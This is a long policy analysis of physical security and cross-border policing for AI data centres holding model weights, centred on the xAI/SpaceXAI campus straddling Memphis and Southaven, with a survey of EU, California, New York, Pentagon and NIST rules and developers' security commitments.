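xAI's first data centre, Colossus, is in an industrial park in southwest Memphis, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *xAI Marks Its Spot in Memphis*. Colossus 2 stands just north of the state line in another part of the city. Its main power plant is across the border in Southaven, Mississippi, and had a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts by July, as Gaffney (2026), in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, reported.

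In December 2025 the company expanded south by buying a building in Southaven, Mississippi, that adjoins Colossus 2 (Bloomberg, *Musk’s xAI Buys Building to Expand ‘Colossus’ Data Center*, 2025). *Tech leader xAI investing more than $20 billion in Southaven*, from the Mississippi Governor's Office, announced the data centre planned for the building. By July 2026 the campus had three data centres and crossed the state line (Hardiman, *SpaceXAI buys 10 acres in Southaven*, 2026). *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reported that Musk expected one new site to open in November and another in December.

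One of those two sites used to be the city's training centre for police and firefighters, according to the Russian trade outlet ServerNews (*Spam и Gun Range*, 2026). Southaven gave its 51-acre training site to a SpaceXAI affiliate in return for 69 acres elsewhere and $40 million for new facilities (DeSoto County News, *Southaven to Relocate Police and Fire Training Center with $40M Investment*). The mayor called this "an unprecedented private investment in public safety facilities" (DeSoto County News, *Southaven to relocate police, fire training center in land-swap deal*). The company said the money would "help strengthen the local emergency response systems" (Daily Memphian, *SpaceXAI says its working on training center for Southaven first responders*, 2026).

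The published terms cover land, money and buildings, but not who would answer an alarm, how soon, or under whose command. Those details would belong in a law enforcement agreement like those nuclear plants seek, and a company might reasonably keep them confidential.

Other companies also have an interest in who responds. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of the chips, alongside SpaceXAI. When a tenant runs its model on another company's machines, the landlord's guards may be protecting weights that their employer does not own.

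### Guards with private powers

Private guards may carry guns and wear uniforms, but for most purposes they have the same powers as any other private person. States mainly regulate who may work as a guard. Tennessee licenses contract guard companies and registers their guards, and it requires extra training for those who carry firearms. Mississippi has no comparable general licence, though its weapons law provides a permit for company guards who carry guns. A guard hired under Mississippi's rules might therefore lack the credentials to patrol a building on the Tennessee side of the campus. The easiest solution is to qualify every guard in both states.

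Mississippi and Tennessee both let private people make arrests. Under *Miss. Code Ann. § 99-3-7* (2018), a private person may arrest someone who commits an indictable offence, or threatens or attempts a breach of the peace, in his presence. He may also arrest someone for a felony he did not see, if the felony was committed and he has reasonable grounds to suspect that person. He must normally tell the person the reason for the arrest. Tennessee's law is similar and covers any public offence committed in the arresting person's presence.

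A guard who arrests someone for a felony takes a legal risk that a police officer does not. If an officer reasonably but wrongly believes that someone has committed a felony, the arrest is usually still lawful. A guard who makes the same mistake, such as taking a technician who has forgotten his badge for a burglar, could face a claim for false imprisonment, and so could his employer.

The states differ more on deadly force. As of 2025, Tennessee allowed reasonable force to end a trespass or protect property, but not deadly force for that purpose alone. Mississippi's law on justifiable homicide also covers resisting a felony in a place of business or employment where the person using force is present. Read literally, that could give a guard inside a Mississippi server hall a wider defence than he would have in Tennessee. The company should still apply the stricter rule across the campus,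 because guards can't stop to work out where the border runs and a court may read the Mississippi law more narrowly than the company's lawyer does.

### An invented intrusion

Suppose another campus straddles the same border, with a gate in Southaven and a server hall in Memphis. Three people climb the fence on the Mississippi side, walk north, break into the hall and take a storage drive. They then run back south to a car, having threatened no one.

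| Stage | Company guard | Southaven officer | Memphis officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trespass in Mississippi | Can order them out, but power to arrest is doubtful | Full police authority | None by virtue of his Memphis post |
| Burglary in Tennessee | Can make a private arrest | Police authority only in fresh pursuit of a suspected Mississippi felon | Full police authority |
| Escape into Mississippi | Can make a private arrest for a felony | Full police authority | Possibly only a private person's powers |

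Trespass at the fence is probably a misdemeanour. It is unclear whether guards in Mississippi could make a private arrest for simple trespass, so they would do better to block the way, keep the intruders in view and call the Southaven police.

The company can't solve this by paying a police force from another town. The Mississippi Attorney General's Office's *Jurisdiction of City Police Officer for Security Purposes* (2021) concerns an airport in the town of Magnolia that the neighbouring city of McComb had established jointly with its county. McComb wanted one of its officers to provide security at an airport board meeting. The Attorney General's Office concluded that he could not do so in his official capacity, because a city officer's authority generally ends at the city limits. By the same reasoning, a contract with a data centre would not extend a city force's powers, since even part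 ownership of the airport did not.

#### Following the intruders north

When the intruders cross into Tennessee, a Southaven officer chasing them may be able to rely on fresh pursuit, the power to continue a chase beyond one's own territory. The Tennessee Code's *Power of officers from other states to arrest* (2026), which dates from 1939, gives an out-of-state officer the same arrest powers as a Tennessee officer if he enters the state in fresh pursuit of a suspected felon. The Tennessee Code's *Part definitions* (2017) requires only reasonable grounds to believe that a felony has been committed, even if none was, and the chase need not begin instantly.

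The officer has this power only if he believes that the person committed a felony in the state the officer came from. In the invented case the intruders had only trespassed in Mississippi, so an officer who followed them into Tennessee would not have this power, even if he then watched them break down a door there. He could try to rely on the private arrest law, but that would give him much the same authority as a guard. If the intruders had done serious damage or attempted a burglary in Mississippi, the felony requirement might be met.

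Police orders follow the same distinction. The Germantown Police Department, in a suburb of Memphis, lets its officers cross a state line only in pursuit of a suspected felon. Local Memphis reported that police from nearby Collierville chased a driver wanted for a misdemeanour until supervisors called them off as they entered Mississippi. The driver then turned round and rammed two police cars. Sheriff's deputies from Marshall County, Mississippi, took up the pursuit, and officers arrested him at around 1 p.m., nearly an hour and a half after police received a call about his erratic driving.

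#### Following them south

Within Mississippi, the Mississippi Code's *Officer may pursue and apprehend offender any place in state* (2015) lets a sheriff follow an offender who escapes into another county, and also covers city police. But none of the chapter headings in the Mississippi Code's *Arrests* (2025) covers officers arriving from another state, so Memphis police in Mississippi may not have the protection that Southaven police have in Tennessee. Other Mississippi laws or an agreement between the forces could provide it, but Memphis police would need to confirm this before relying on it.

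Without such authority, a Memphis officer would probably have to rely on a private citizen's power of arrest. In the 1968 case *Nash v. State*, Mississippi's Supreme Court treated an officer who was outside his territory and not in hot pursuit as a private citizen. That officer was from within the state, but the reasoning could apply to one from Tennessee. Since burglary is a felony, the Memphis officer might still make a lawful arrest, but he would have a weaker claim to police powers and legal protection if something went wrong.

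A thief can still be convicted if the arresting officer was outside their territory. In *James Robert Delker v. State of Mississippi*, a state appeal court upheld the conviction of a defendant whom a small town's police chief had arrested outside the town. The ruling may be more useful to a prosecutor than to a city defending its officer against a lawsuit.

The Mississippi Legislature's *House Bill 1285* (1997) proposed letting the governor make pursuit agreements with neighbouring states. Its *House Bill 953* (2000), which passed the state House, would have directed the Commissioner of Public Safety to seek them. If enacted, either bill would have helped the Memphis police only after Tennessee signed an agreement. It would be simpler for Mississippi to enact a direct counterpart to Tennessee's 1939 law.

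Memphis and Southaven police do help each other in practice. Local Memphis' *Memphis police arrest three carjacking suspects after car chase crossed into Mississippi* describes a chase that ended with three arrests in Southaven, where local officers assisted. After another chase, Bakken reported that four suspects faced felony charges in Memphis and further charges in Southaven, including being fugitives from justice. These examples suggest that a Memphis officer would probably get help with burglars in a car, but they give little idea of how the forces would work together during a shooting inside a data hall, among dozens of armed people in guard uniforms whom they don't know.

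#### Custody of the people and the drive

If Southaven police stop the car, Memphis officers can't simply drive the suspects back to Tennessee. Unless a suspect agrees to return, the states have to go through extradition, the formal process for handing him over. SuperTalk's *Horn Lake man to spend 5 years in prison for high-speed chase* reports that a suspect who fled from Olive Branch, Mississippi, into Tennessee was extradited after officers from the two states caught him together. The Tennessee Code's *Uniform Criminal Extradition Act* (2025) also allows arrest without a warrant over a felony in another state, so a Tennessee officer has more than one way to hold a suspect from Mississippi.

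The stolen drive is more urgent because police will want to keep it as evidence and may not realise that a device worth a few hundred dollars holds extremely valuable model weights. If the weights are unencrypted, someone could copy them in an ordinary police evidence room. The developer should agree in advance on sealed packaging, restricted access and a quick handover to federal agents with suitable storage. It can't demand the drive back at the roadside, since prosecutors in either state may need it.

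### Mutual aid, command and liability

A mutual aid agreement could settle most of these questions before an alarm. It would let officers from one force work in the other's territory when that force asks, even if they aren't chasing someone over the line. The agreement needs a legal basis in both Tennessee and Mississippi, because a city alone can't give its officers powers in another state.

Every state belongs to the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, which lets one state send people to help another after a governor declares an emergency. Its terms are a useful model for the details of a cross-border policing agreement. Visiting responders keep their own leaders, but the requesting state has operational control. They can make arrests only if the requesting state specifically authorizes it, and they count as its agents for claims over injury or damage. The compact suits a flood or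 a long siege, but no governor could declare an emergency and request help within the nine minutes a burglar needs.

The liability from a chase across a jurisdictional boundary is easy to underestimate. In 2014 police from Madison, Mississippi, chased suspected car burglars through Jackson. The chase left a bystander in critical condition and did $30,000 of damage to a building, according to the Jackson Free Press. Jackson's police complained that the Madison officers had no authority to arrest anyone for a crime in Jackson. A state line between the two cities would have complicated the dispute further. In MPB's *Hot Pursuit Jurisdictions in MS*, a Madison captain later said that his force's policy is for a dispatcher to tell the other force immediately, usually by radio and otherwise by telephone.

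After an incident at a data centre, several organisations could blame one another. If the landlord hires a guard company, their contract determines who pays for a guard's mistake. A tenant that loses its weights may sue both. If the landlord's manager asks a Memphis officer to enter a Mississippi building, the officer's city will need to know whether it is still liable for what he does there. The agreement should name the agency in command on each side of the border, provide for a handover when an incident crosses it, and require insurance. Guards should stop giving tactical orders when the responsible police commander takes charge, but someone from the site must stay with the commander because the police won't know which door leads to the weights.

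### Arrival and sufficient strength

Police departments measure response times from different points. One may count from when someone answers the emergency call, another from when it sends a car. Neither figure includes the time a guard spends deciding whether an alarm is genuine, so response times can look more reassuring than they should.

At the invented data centre from the first section, a 5-minute response gave a 0.94 probability of interruption. Suppose the site took that figure from the local police's published response time, which covers only the time from dispatch to arrival. If the guard takes 1 minute to check the alarm, the call and transfer take 2, and the dispatcher needs 2 more to find a free car, the first officers arrive 10 minutes after the alarm. The fence alarm left only 9 minutes for a response, so the probability of interruption is zero.

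A state line can add to the delay in emergency response, because a mobile phone may connect through a mast in the other state and reach the wrong emergency centre, which then has to transfer the call. A fixed line from the guards to both dispatch centres avoids this. The guards also need to say which state the intruders are in and where responders should enter, because the campus's postal address may be in a different state from the break-in.

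Responding faster seems to help police catch offenders. Blanes i Vidal and Kirchmaier (2018) studied Greater Manchester Police by comparing nearby places on opposite sides of police division boundaries. They found that a 10 per cent longer response reduced the chance of clearing a crime by 4.7 percentage points, which challenged an older view that response times made little difference. But police can clear a crime by identifying the burglar the next day, when he may already have copied the weights. The study therefore supports faster policing in general, but a developer can't use it to estimate how likely police are to interrupt a theft.

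The first police car's arrival time is also a poor measure of when enough officers have come. At the Metcalf substation, the first police arrived ten minutes after the emergency call, but deputies later asked why further support had taken more than five hours. At a school in Uvalde, Texas, in 2022, officers entered within about three minutes of the gunman, but police did not stop him until 77 minutes after he entered. Hundreds of officers eventually came. Both responses would look fast in a log that recorded only the first arrival, although neither case involved a data centre and the failures were different.

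A site should therefore ask the police to estimate separately when the first car will arrive, when enough officers to confront an armed group will arrive, and when those officers will be ready to go in. A data centre also needs to measure the time from the gate to the hall, because the police department will count officers as having arrived even if they are waiting at a locked mantrap while the intruders carry on working.

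### State police, federal agents and soldiers

State police can bring more officers, but their powers are limited. Mississippi's highway patrol officers have limited authority set by statute, according to the Mississippi Attorney General's Office's *Highway Patrol Jurisdiction* (2021). They may arrest someone anywhere in the state for a felony, misdemeanour or breach of the peace committed in their presence. That power would help during a burglary, but if officers arrive after the intruders have left, their other powers would need to be checked.

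FBI agents can make arrests for federal crimes on both sides of the state line, and stealing weights could involve trade secrets or espionage for a foreign government. Carrying a stolen drive across the line might also break a federal law on stolen goods. That law less clearly covers the file alone, because a federal appeal court ruled in 2012 that stolen computer code was not "goods" under it. The Mississippi Code's *Who may make arrests* (2015) lets many federal officers make arrests for Mississippi offences when they are cooperating with local police.

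The FBI investigates crimes and does not patrol industrial estates. Its specialist teams can help with a hostage siege or a search for stolen weights, but they would be close enough to interrupt a short raid only if they already expected it.

Governors command their states' National Guard forces in most domestic emergencies. Guard soldiers can support the police under state law, but they need time to assemble. A state's Guard reaction force is designed to send its first 75 to 125 people within about eight hours. The legality of a deployment can also be disputed. In November 2025 a Tennessee judge, Patricia Head Moskal, ruled against the governor's use of Guard soldiers to fight crime in Memphis, though she delayed her order so that the state could appeal. A governor may therefore be unable to keep soldiers posted outside a data centre there indefinitely.

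Federal troops face stricter limits. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force to enforce the law, unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The Act also covers National Guard soldiers when the president has called them into federal service, but not when they serve under a governor. The military can still provide police with some equipment, training and information.

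The best-known exception is the Insurrection Act, which allows the president to use troops against an insurrection at a state's request. In some cases the president can act without a request, such as when rebellion makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. Only a very broad reading of the Act would cover a few burglars at a data centre, but the president could treat a foreign commando raid as an armed attack on the country rather than a police matter. Guards at the fence might not know whether they were facing burglars or commandos.

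Congress has made a narrower exception for nuclear material. If an emergency exceeds what civilian police can handle, the Attorney General may ask the Defense Department for help, which can include arrests. No similar law covers model weights. But the government has a stronger interest in some of them than it used to. When the Justice Department intervened in a pollution lawsuit over the Southaven power plant, the Pentagon's AI chief told the court that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work, according to Gaffney. That is a serious argument for planning with federal agencies, but it does not give a private data centre the legal status of a military base.

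### Data centres on Energy Department land

A developer could avoid part of the local policing problem by building on federal land. In July 2025 the Energy Department selected four sites for private AI data centres and power projects: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. A developer still needed a lease, which would have to specify whether government contractors or the developer's own guards would protect the building.

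Congress has already allowed some privately employed guards to hold limited public powers. Under section 161k of the Atomic Energy Act, the Energy Department can authorise its contractors' guards to carry firearms and make arrests without a warrant. They may arrest someone only if that person is in the area of the offence or fleeing directly from it. Section 161A is a separate provision that covers the weapons guards at licensed nuclear sites may use.

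Those powers might not protect a private model. Guards can use them only to enforce laws about government property in the custody of the Energy Department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or certain contractors and licensees, or criminal provisions of the Atomic Energy Act. A tenant's weights are not government property, and its accelerators probably aren't either. The department might be able to apply the Act's trespass rules to the leased land. Guards could then arrest an intruder for entering, even if they had no special power to arrest him for stealing the model.

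The department's rules allow its guards to use deadly force when it reasonably appears necessary to prevent the theft of a nuclear weapon, or of weapons material above a certain quantity. The rules contain no equivalent for model weights, so the same guards at the same federal site might not be allowed to shoot a thief fleeing with a drive that contains them.

Federal land may create another boundary problem. The federal government has sole criminal jurisdiction in some places, shares it with the state in others, and elsewhere simply owns the land. Local police may need different permission in each case. Federal guards don't guarantee a good response either. In 2012, guards at the Y-12 complex at Oak Ridge ignored the alarms.

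### Should AI sites have special police?

Railway companies have a form of the power that a campus on a state line would need. Under federal law, a railway police officer commissioned in one state can enforce the law in other states where the company owns property, to protect its passengers, staff, property and freight. The officer can work for a private company. Congress could create a similar power for AI sites, or the two states could agree on one. The Tennessee Code also has a provision for peace officers of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company.

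The practical case for special police is good. They could be on site all night, know the building, and keep their powers when pursuing a thief across the state line. They could also train with the guards every week, which a busy city force can't do. With police already there, the site wouldn't have to rely on a published response time, which is a misleading guide to when useful help will arrive.

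Cost is probably the weakest objection, at least for the largest developers. If officers cost as much as the guards in the earlier estimate, a force of that size would cost $6.6 million a year, which the company should pay. Recruitment is a greater worry, because a developer can outbid a city for experienced officers and leave the surrounding neighbourhood with a slower police response.

Even with special powers, police could not use deadly force merely to stop an unarmed, non-dangerous suspect from escaping. The Supreme Court set this limit in *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), a case about a Memphis police officer who shot a fleeing burglary suspect. The Tennessee Code's section *Use of deadly force by a law enforcement officer* also requires that officers have no other reasonable means of arresting the suspect. Special police could arrest a thief on both sides of the state line, but they would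 still need barriers to stop him from escaping with a stolen drive.

The danger that a data centre's police will abuse their powers is harder to dismiss. From the 1860s to 1931, Pennsylvania gave police commissions to officers paid by coal and iron companies. The companies used them against striking workers, and after some of them beat a miner to death in 1929, the state came under pressure to end the system. An AI company may face fewer strikes, but it can face strong local opposition, and its police are much more likely to encounter protesters than foreign agents. At Southaven, residents complain of noise and exhaust from the turbines, and the civil rights group NAACP has sued over the power plant.

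An officer who depends on the company for his wages may find it hard to treat those people fairly. The $40 million for Southaven's training facilities raises a milder version of the same concern. The city may well need better facilities, and nobody has shown that the money affected a police decision. But residents who complain about the company can reasonably wonder whether police who train in facilities it paid for can be neutral.

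Federal officers would be more independent of the company, but they would be using public resources to protect a private firm's most valuable asset, perhaps while that firm was fighting local regulators or the government itself. In return, the government should be able to inspect the site, set a security standard and withdraw its officers if the owner failed to meet it. Otherwise a developer could choose a site that is hard to protect, spend too little on physical security and rely on the government to make up for both.

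A limited public force paid for by the sites it protects looks better than a company police department. The force's officers should answer to a public chief, and their powers should be confined to the campus and immediate pursuit. An outside body should handle complaints, and the company should have no say over arrests or discipline. Even such a force would be excessive for most AI data centres. A border campus could begin with guards qualified in both states, a cross-border police agreement and a Mississippi fresh pursuit law. If joint exercises then showed that police still arrived too late or with too few officers, the owner would have a stronger case for officers of its own.

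## What AI laws and developers' policies require

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States don't require guards, a maximum response time or an agreement with the police. The most specific text, a European code, has one clause on who may enter a data centre. California and New York ask developers only about their "cybersecurity practices". A provision for US defence contractors mentions physical security but leaves the Defense Department to write the rules.

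### The European code

The EU's AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has this risk. These developers must provide an adequate level of "cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, so the term also covers the data centre building.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a Code of Practice from July 2025, sets out the detailed requirements. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. Under the Code, a developer first writes a Security Goal, which names the attackers it means to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects. A developer could therefore leave out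 foreign commandos by deciding that it doesn't expect them, although it must consider its models' current and near-future capabilities.

An appendix lists the security measures. The developer must limit physical access to data centres and other sensitive workplaces to the people who need it, and must regularly inspect them for unauthorised people or devices. The stated aim is to prevent unauthorised physical access to the machines that hold the weights, which amounts to denial. But the measures are better suited to stopping a covert intruder than an armed team, which could force its way in despite an access list.

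The Code also doesn't define "regular". RAND's example for SL3 is a monthly search for devices, but a developer that searched once a year could also call its inspections regular. A planted device would then stay in place for six months on average.

Other measures reduce what a burglar could gain. The developer must keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights, which should reveal any forgotten backup in an ordinary office. It must encrypt stored weights as appropriate and decrypt them only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. It must also run background checks on people with access to the weights and have testers try to get past its physical access controls. A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim.

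The Code's reporting rules may do more for physical security than its access clause. Before selling a model in the EU, a developer must describe its Security Goal and security measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The developer must explain how the measures meet the goal and how far they follow guidance such as RAND's report on model weights. It must also supply any available reports from outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality allows. It may redact its own report only where national security law requires it. An official could therefore see whether a company had planned for a raid and, if it had not, ask why.

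The Code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Several leading companies signed it or said they would, with "some notable exceptions" (A&O Shearman, *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code*). Meta was one of the companies that refused. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

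The Act's duties for these models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Security Management's *EU Commission Releases Security Requirements for Advanced General-Purpose AI Providers*. The Future of Life Institute's examples of enforcement are requests for information, access to models and recalls. None of these involves inspecting a data centre, so the Commission may have to assess physical security from documents.

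### California and New York

California's *SB 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. It must cover ten subjects, including "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

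The clause covers the theft of a drive containing the weights, since that transfers them, but it doesn't clearly cover physical protections such as fences, guards and doors. A developer could plausibly satisfy it by writing only about passwords and encryption. Physical security might still fall under another of the ten subjects, the company's use of national and international standards. ISO 27001, the main international standard for information security, and SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls, both include controls on buildings. But California requires the company only to describe its approach to such standards and doesn't specify which to adopt.

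The company must also comply with its own framework. If it published a promise that guards would reach every alarm within five minutes, the state could penalise it if they took eight. A promise of "appropriate physical safeguards" would give the state much less to enforce. A cautious lawyer would recommend the vaguer wording, so the law may discourage the specific commitments that would be most useful.

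Under California's reporting rule, theft of a frontier model's weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If burglars copied the weights without hurting anyone, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft as such an incident. When an incident qualifies, the developer has 15 days to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police. The Act doesn't require developers to arrange anything with the police before an incident.

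The state's Attorney General enforces the law through civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). That maximum is less than two months' wages for the guard force in the earlier estimate.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and signed those changes on 27 March 2026. They replaced much of the original text with text from California's law, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reported. Like California's, the security clause is limited to "cybersecurity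 practices" for unreleased weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

New York differs because, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, its Department of Financial Services has broad power to write rules under the Act as well as enforce it. The department already regulates cybersecurity at banks and insurers, and its rule requires their cybersecurity policies to address physical security. It could interpret "cybersecurity" the same way for AI developers. Such a rule would be much less specific than a required response time, but it would at least establish that developers must consider physical security.

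### Companies that supply the Pentagon

The U.S. Congress was more explicit about physical security in its rules for military suppliers. Its *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), which became law in December 2025, requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of "cybersecurity and physical security standards" for AI that the department acquires. The framework must cover theft, tampering, insiders and the supply chain, and it extends to model weights. The department must then change its procurement rules, or take similar action, to make contractors follow the framework.

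The section applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host the AI under an agreement with the department. It can therefore cover a cloud company that hosts a model somebody else trained, whereas the California and New York laws apply to developers. Suppliers that can't meet the terms mainly risk losing the work.

Section 1513 requires less physical security than its heading suggests. It does not mention barriers, guards, alarms or police, and its passage on the most dangerous attackers refers only to "cyber threat actors". That passage does, however, require the strictest tier to give protection similar to that of national security systems. Many of those systems hold classified information, so the department might adopt the 5- and 15-minute response times from the rules for classified facilities. Those response times have problems, including that one unarmed guard can satisfy them.

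Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* explains that the framework must also build on the department's existing schemes, such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. The certification already requires many contractors to escort visitors, log physical access and monitor their premises. These rules are sensible for a company that makes aircraft parts, but they wouldn't stop an armed team.

Section 1513 gives no deadline for the framework. The Secretary had to send Congress's defence committees a progress update within 180 days (by mid-June 2026), but the section doesn't require him to publish it. The section itself imposes no duty on contractors until the department acts. The Secretary must also weigh the security benefits of each rule against any slowing of AI development, which gives suppliers an argument against expensive rules.

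### NIST's draft stops at the computing environment

The federal government's AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, and NIST responded with a draft in July 2026. The draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers and looks for new threats. It covers the machines, networks, storage and software. It leaves out the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff, all of which NIST has assigned to a related project.

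The separation is reasonable, since experts on accelerator firmware are unlikely to know how long a wall can withstand forced entry. But the published draft therefore contains no physical standard for developers to meet. The public could comment until 25 September. The July workshop described in NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* had facility construction and physical security on its agenda. The draft is voluntary for private companies.

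Voluntary NIST guidance can become compulsory through federal contracts. Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) says that agencies have written earlier NIST publications into their contracts and could do the same with this one. It also notes that the draft describes security as a responsibility shared between operators, tenants and model owners, but gives operators more of the work. If the physical standard does the same, it will need to specify which operator is meant.

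Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware fails daily, and sometimes hourly, at the density of a modern AI hall. Each repair can bring a technician with tools and spare parts to a machine that may hold weights. The "required personnel" under the European code may therefore include many people, and guards would have to search many bags.

### What developers and cloud companies promise

Developers' own policies cover only part of this area. In May 2025 Anthropic began applying its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections when it released Claude Opus 4. It described more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and limits on how fast data could leave the secure environment. Anthropic aimed the protections at criminals and other sophisticated attackers outside government, but not at state operations that specifically target the company.

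The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed physical security among the expected ways to control access, but gave no details. It called for independent checks of the security programme and reports to the company's management. It also required Anthropic to document how models running on a partner's premises would meet the same criteria, which is valuable because Anthropic rents much of its computing power. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so this version shows only what it promised in 2025.

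In a 2024 article on secure infrastructure, OpenAI listed fortified sites, constant monitoring, bans on carrying in data-storage devices and two-person rules as conventional protections. It also suggested research into remote "kill switches" that would isolate a data centre or wipe its data after a break-in, which resembles key erasure. OpenAI described these measures as what the industry would need, but didn't commit to any of them. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework made stronger security a condition for models with "High" capability.

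The February 2025 update to Google's Frontier Safety Framework recommended security levels from RAND's scale, with higher levels for more capable models. This incorporates RAND's building rules by reference, such as the two locked or staffed entrances at SL3. However, Google described security generally in line with those levels, which a company could claim to have while omitting a specific requirement.

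Cloud companies publish more about their buildings than developers do. Amazon has said it gives staff access to a data centre only for an approved reason and a limited time. Microsoft has described guards at the entrances, biometric checks and metal detectors. Google has described six layers of protection between the property line and the place where it destroys old drives. This much detail is probably enough for an ordinary business choosing a cloud provider.

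Outside auditors also check these controls. Most large cloud companies obtain a SOC 2 report, in which an accountancy firm tests whether controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months. The firm may test physical access, for example by comparing a sample of entry records with approvals. But the company chooses and describes many of the controls itself, and SOC 2 sets no minimum number of guards. Checking that visitors signed in doesn't show whether guards could stop an intruder.

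The developers' policies and cloud companies' public descriptions from 2024 and 2025 didn't include alarm response times or mention any agreement with a police force. Some sites probably have both and keep them private, as they should if the details would help an attacker. Customers can ask to see them under a confidentiality agreement, but the public can't tell whether a site has rehearsed a plan with the police or its guards would call the emergency number and wait.

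### When the developer rents the building

A company's promise about physical security is only as reliable as its control over the building. A developer may rent accelerators from a cloud company, which leases a hall from a landlord, who hires guards from a security firm. All four companies help stop burglars, but AI law applies mainly to the developer.

| Company | What it typically controls | What binds it |
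|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, encryption keys, its own staff | The EU Act, and the state laws if it is large enough |
| Cloud company | Servers, the hall and its technicians | Its contract with the developer, and section 1513 rules if it hosts military AI |
| Landlord | Fence, outer doors, cameras, the guard contract | The lease |
| Security firm | Guards' training and shifts | The guard contract and state licensing law |

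The guards in this example have no direct duty to the developer. They may fulfil their contract even if they take 20 minutes to answer an alarm because the landlord pays for only one patrol. That delay may still put the developer in breach of its commitments under the European code, though it employs nobody at the site.

The remedy is to write the same duties into every contract in the chain. A developer needs the right to inspect the hall, test the guards, see alarm records and approve changes to the guard contract. It also needs prompt notice of every real intrusion, even into another tenant's space. Section 1513 may encourage these terms for military work, but the developer has to negotiate them for everything else. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) suggests that the developer may be in a weak bargaining position. It describes vacancies near zero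 for a third consecutive year and tenants who take whatever space they can get.

Shah and Feldman focus mostly on colocation, in which several companies rent racks in one building and share its power, cooling and network connections. By their figures, it accounts for more than 90 per cent of the world's public data centres and about a fifth of global computing capacity. A tenant's staff have a legitimate reason to be in the building, so they can pass the fence and front door without setting off an alarm. They could then plant a listening device near another tenant's rack or swap a part. Short-term contractors who service many tenants' machines have similar opportunities.

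In the interruption calculation for the invented data centre, the fence and building-door sensors would contribute nothing against a tenant. That would leave only the hall sensor, and a shared hall might not have one, since other tenants come and go. The walls of a locked cage around the developer's racks would then be the outer perimeter, with perhaps a minute or two of delay behind it.

Shah and Feldman warn that an American company could be training its most advanced model one rack away from a Chinese tenant bound by Beijing's intelligence laws. They cite no case of weights being stolen this way, and the scenario is probably unusual for frontier training, because the largest runs need tens of thousands of linked accelerators and developers tend to take whole halls or buildings for them. Shared space is more likely to hold a backup or a smaller cluster that answers users' questions. But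 those copies contain the same weights, so they would be just as useful to a thief.

Data centre landlords rarely disclose who their other tenants are. Guo and Tomlinson describe a related "trust dilemma" when several customers share machines. Users want to keep their data private, the model's owner wants to protect its weights, and the operator has to protect the site from its own customers. Technical isolation can help all three against software attacks, but it doesn't stop another tenant from physically tampering with the hardware.

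A US Commerce Department rule of January 2025 restricted where weights could be stored and set safeguards for the data centres, including separate servers for weights. Shah and Feldman call the rule "effectively dead", along with an earlier proposal that would have made cloud companies verify their customers. They want regulators to set baseline standards for access to sensitive AI facilities, staff screening and checks on incoming hardware. US regulators couldn't impose these standards on foreign landlords, so for sites abroad Shah and Feldman instead advise companies to find out who their neighbours are.

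### How secure the laboratories are now

Nobody has published an independent measurement of how well frontier developers protect their buildings. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, gave the best-known public estimate in a talk on 30 May 2025. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, put most frontier laboratories at the end of SL2 and moving into SL3. She thought a few of the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4, while other laboratories were much lower.

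She said this was her own estimate and noted that the companies don't state their levels publicly. Her task force worked with people across the industry, so she was better placed to judge than most outsiders. She also leads a project to raise security, which gives her some reason to emphasise the shortfall. The estimate is now more than 16 months old. It also covers security as a whole, so a laboratory at SL3 on average could have excellent network controls but rent space from a landlord with weak physical security.

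RAND's benchmarks call for armed guards only at SL5, so if she was also right about the buildings, few of them would have been ready for a raid.

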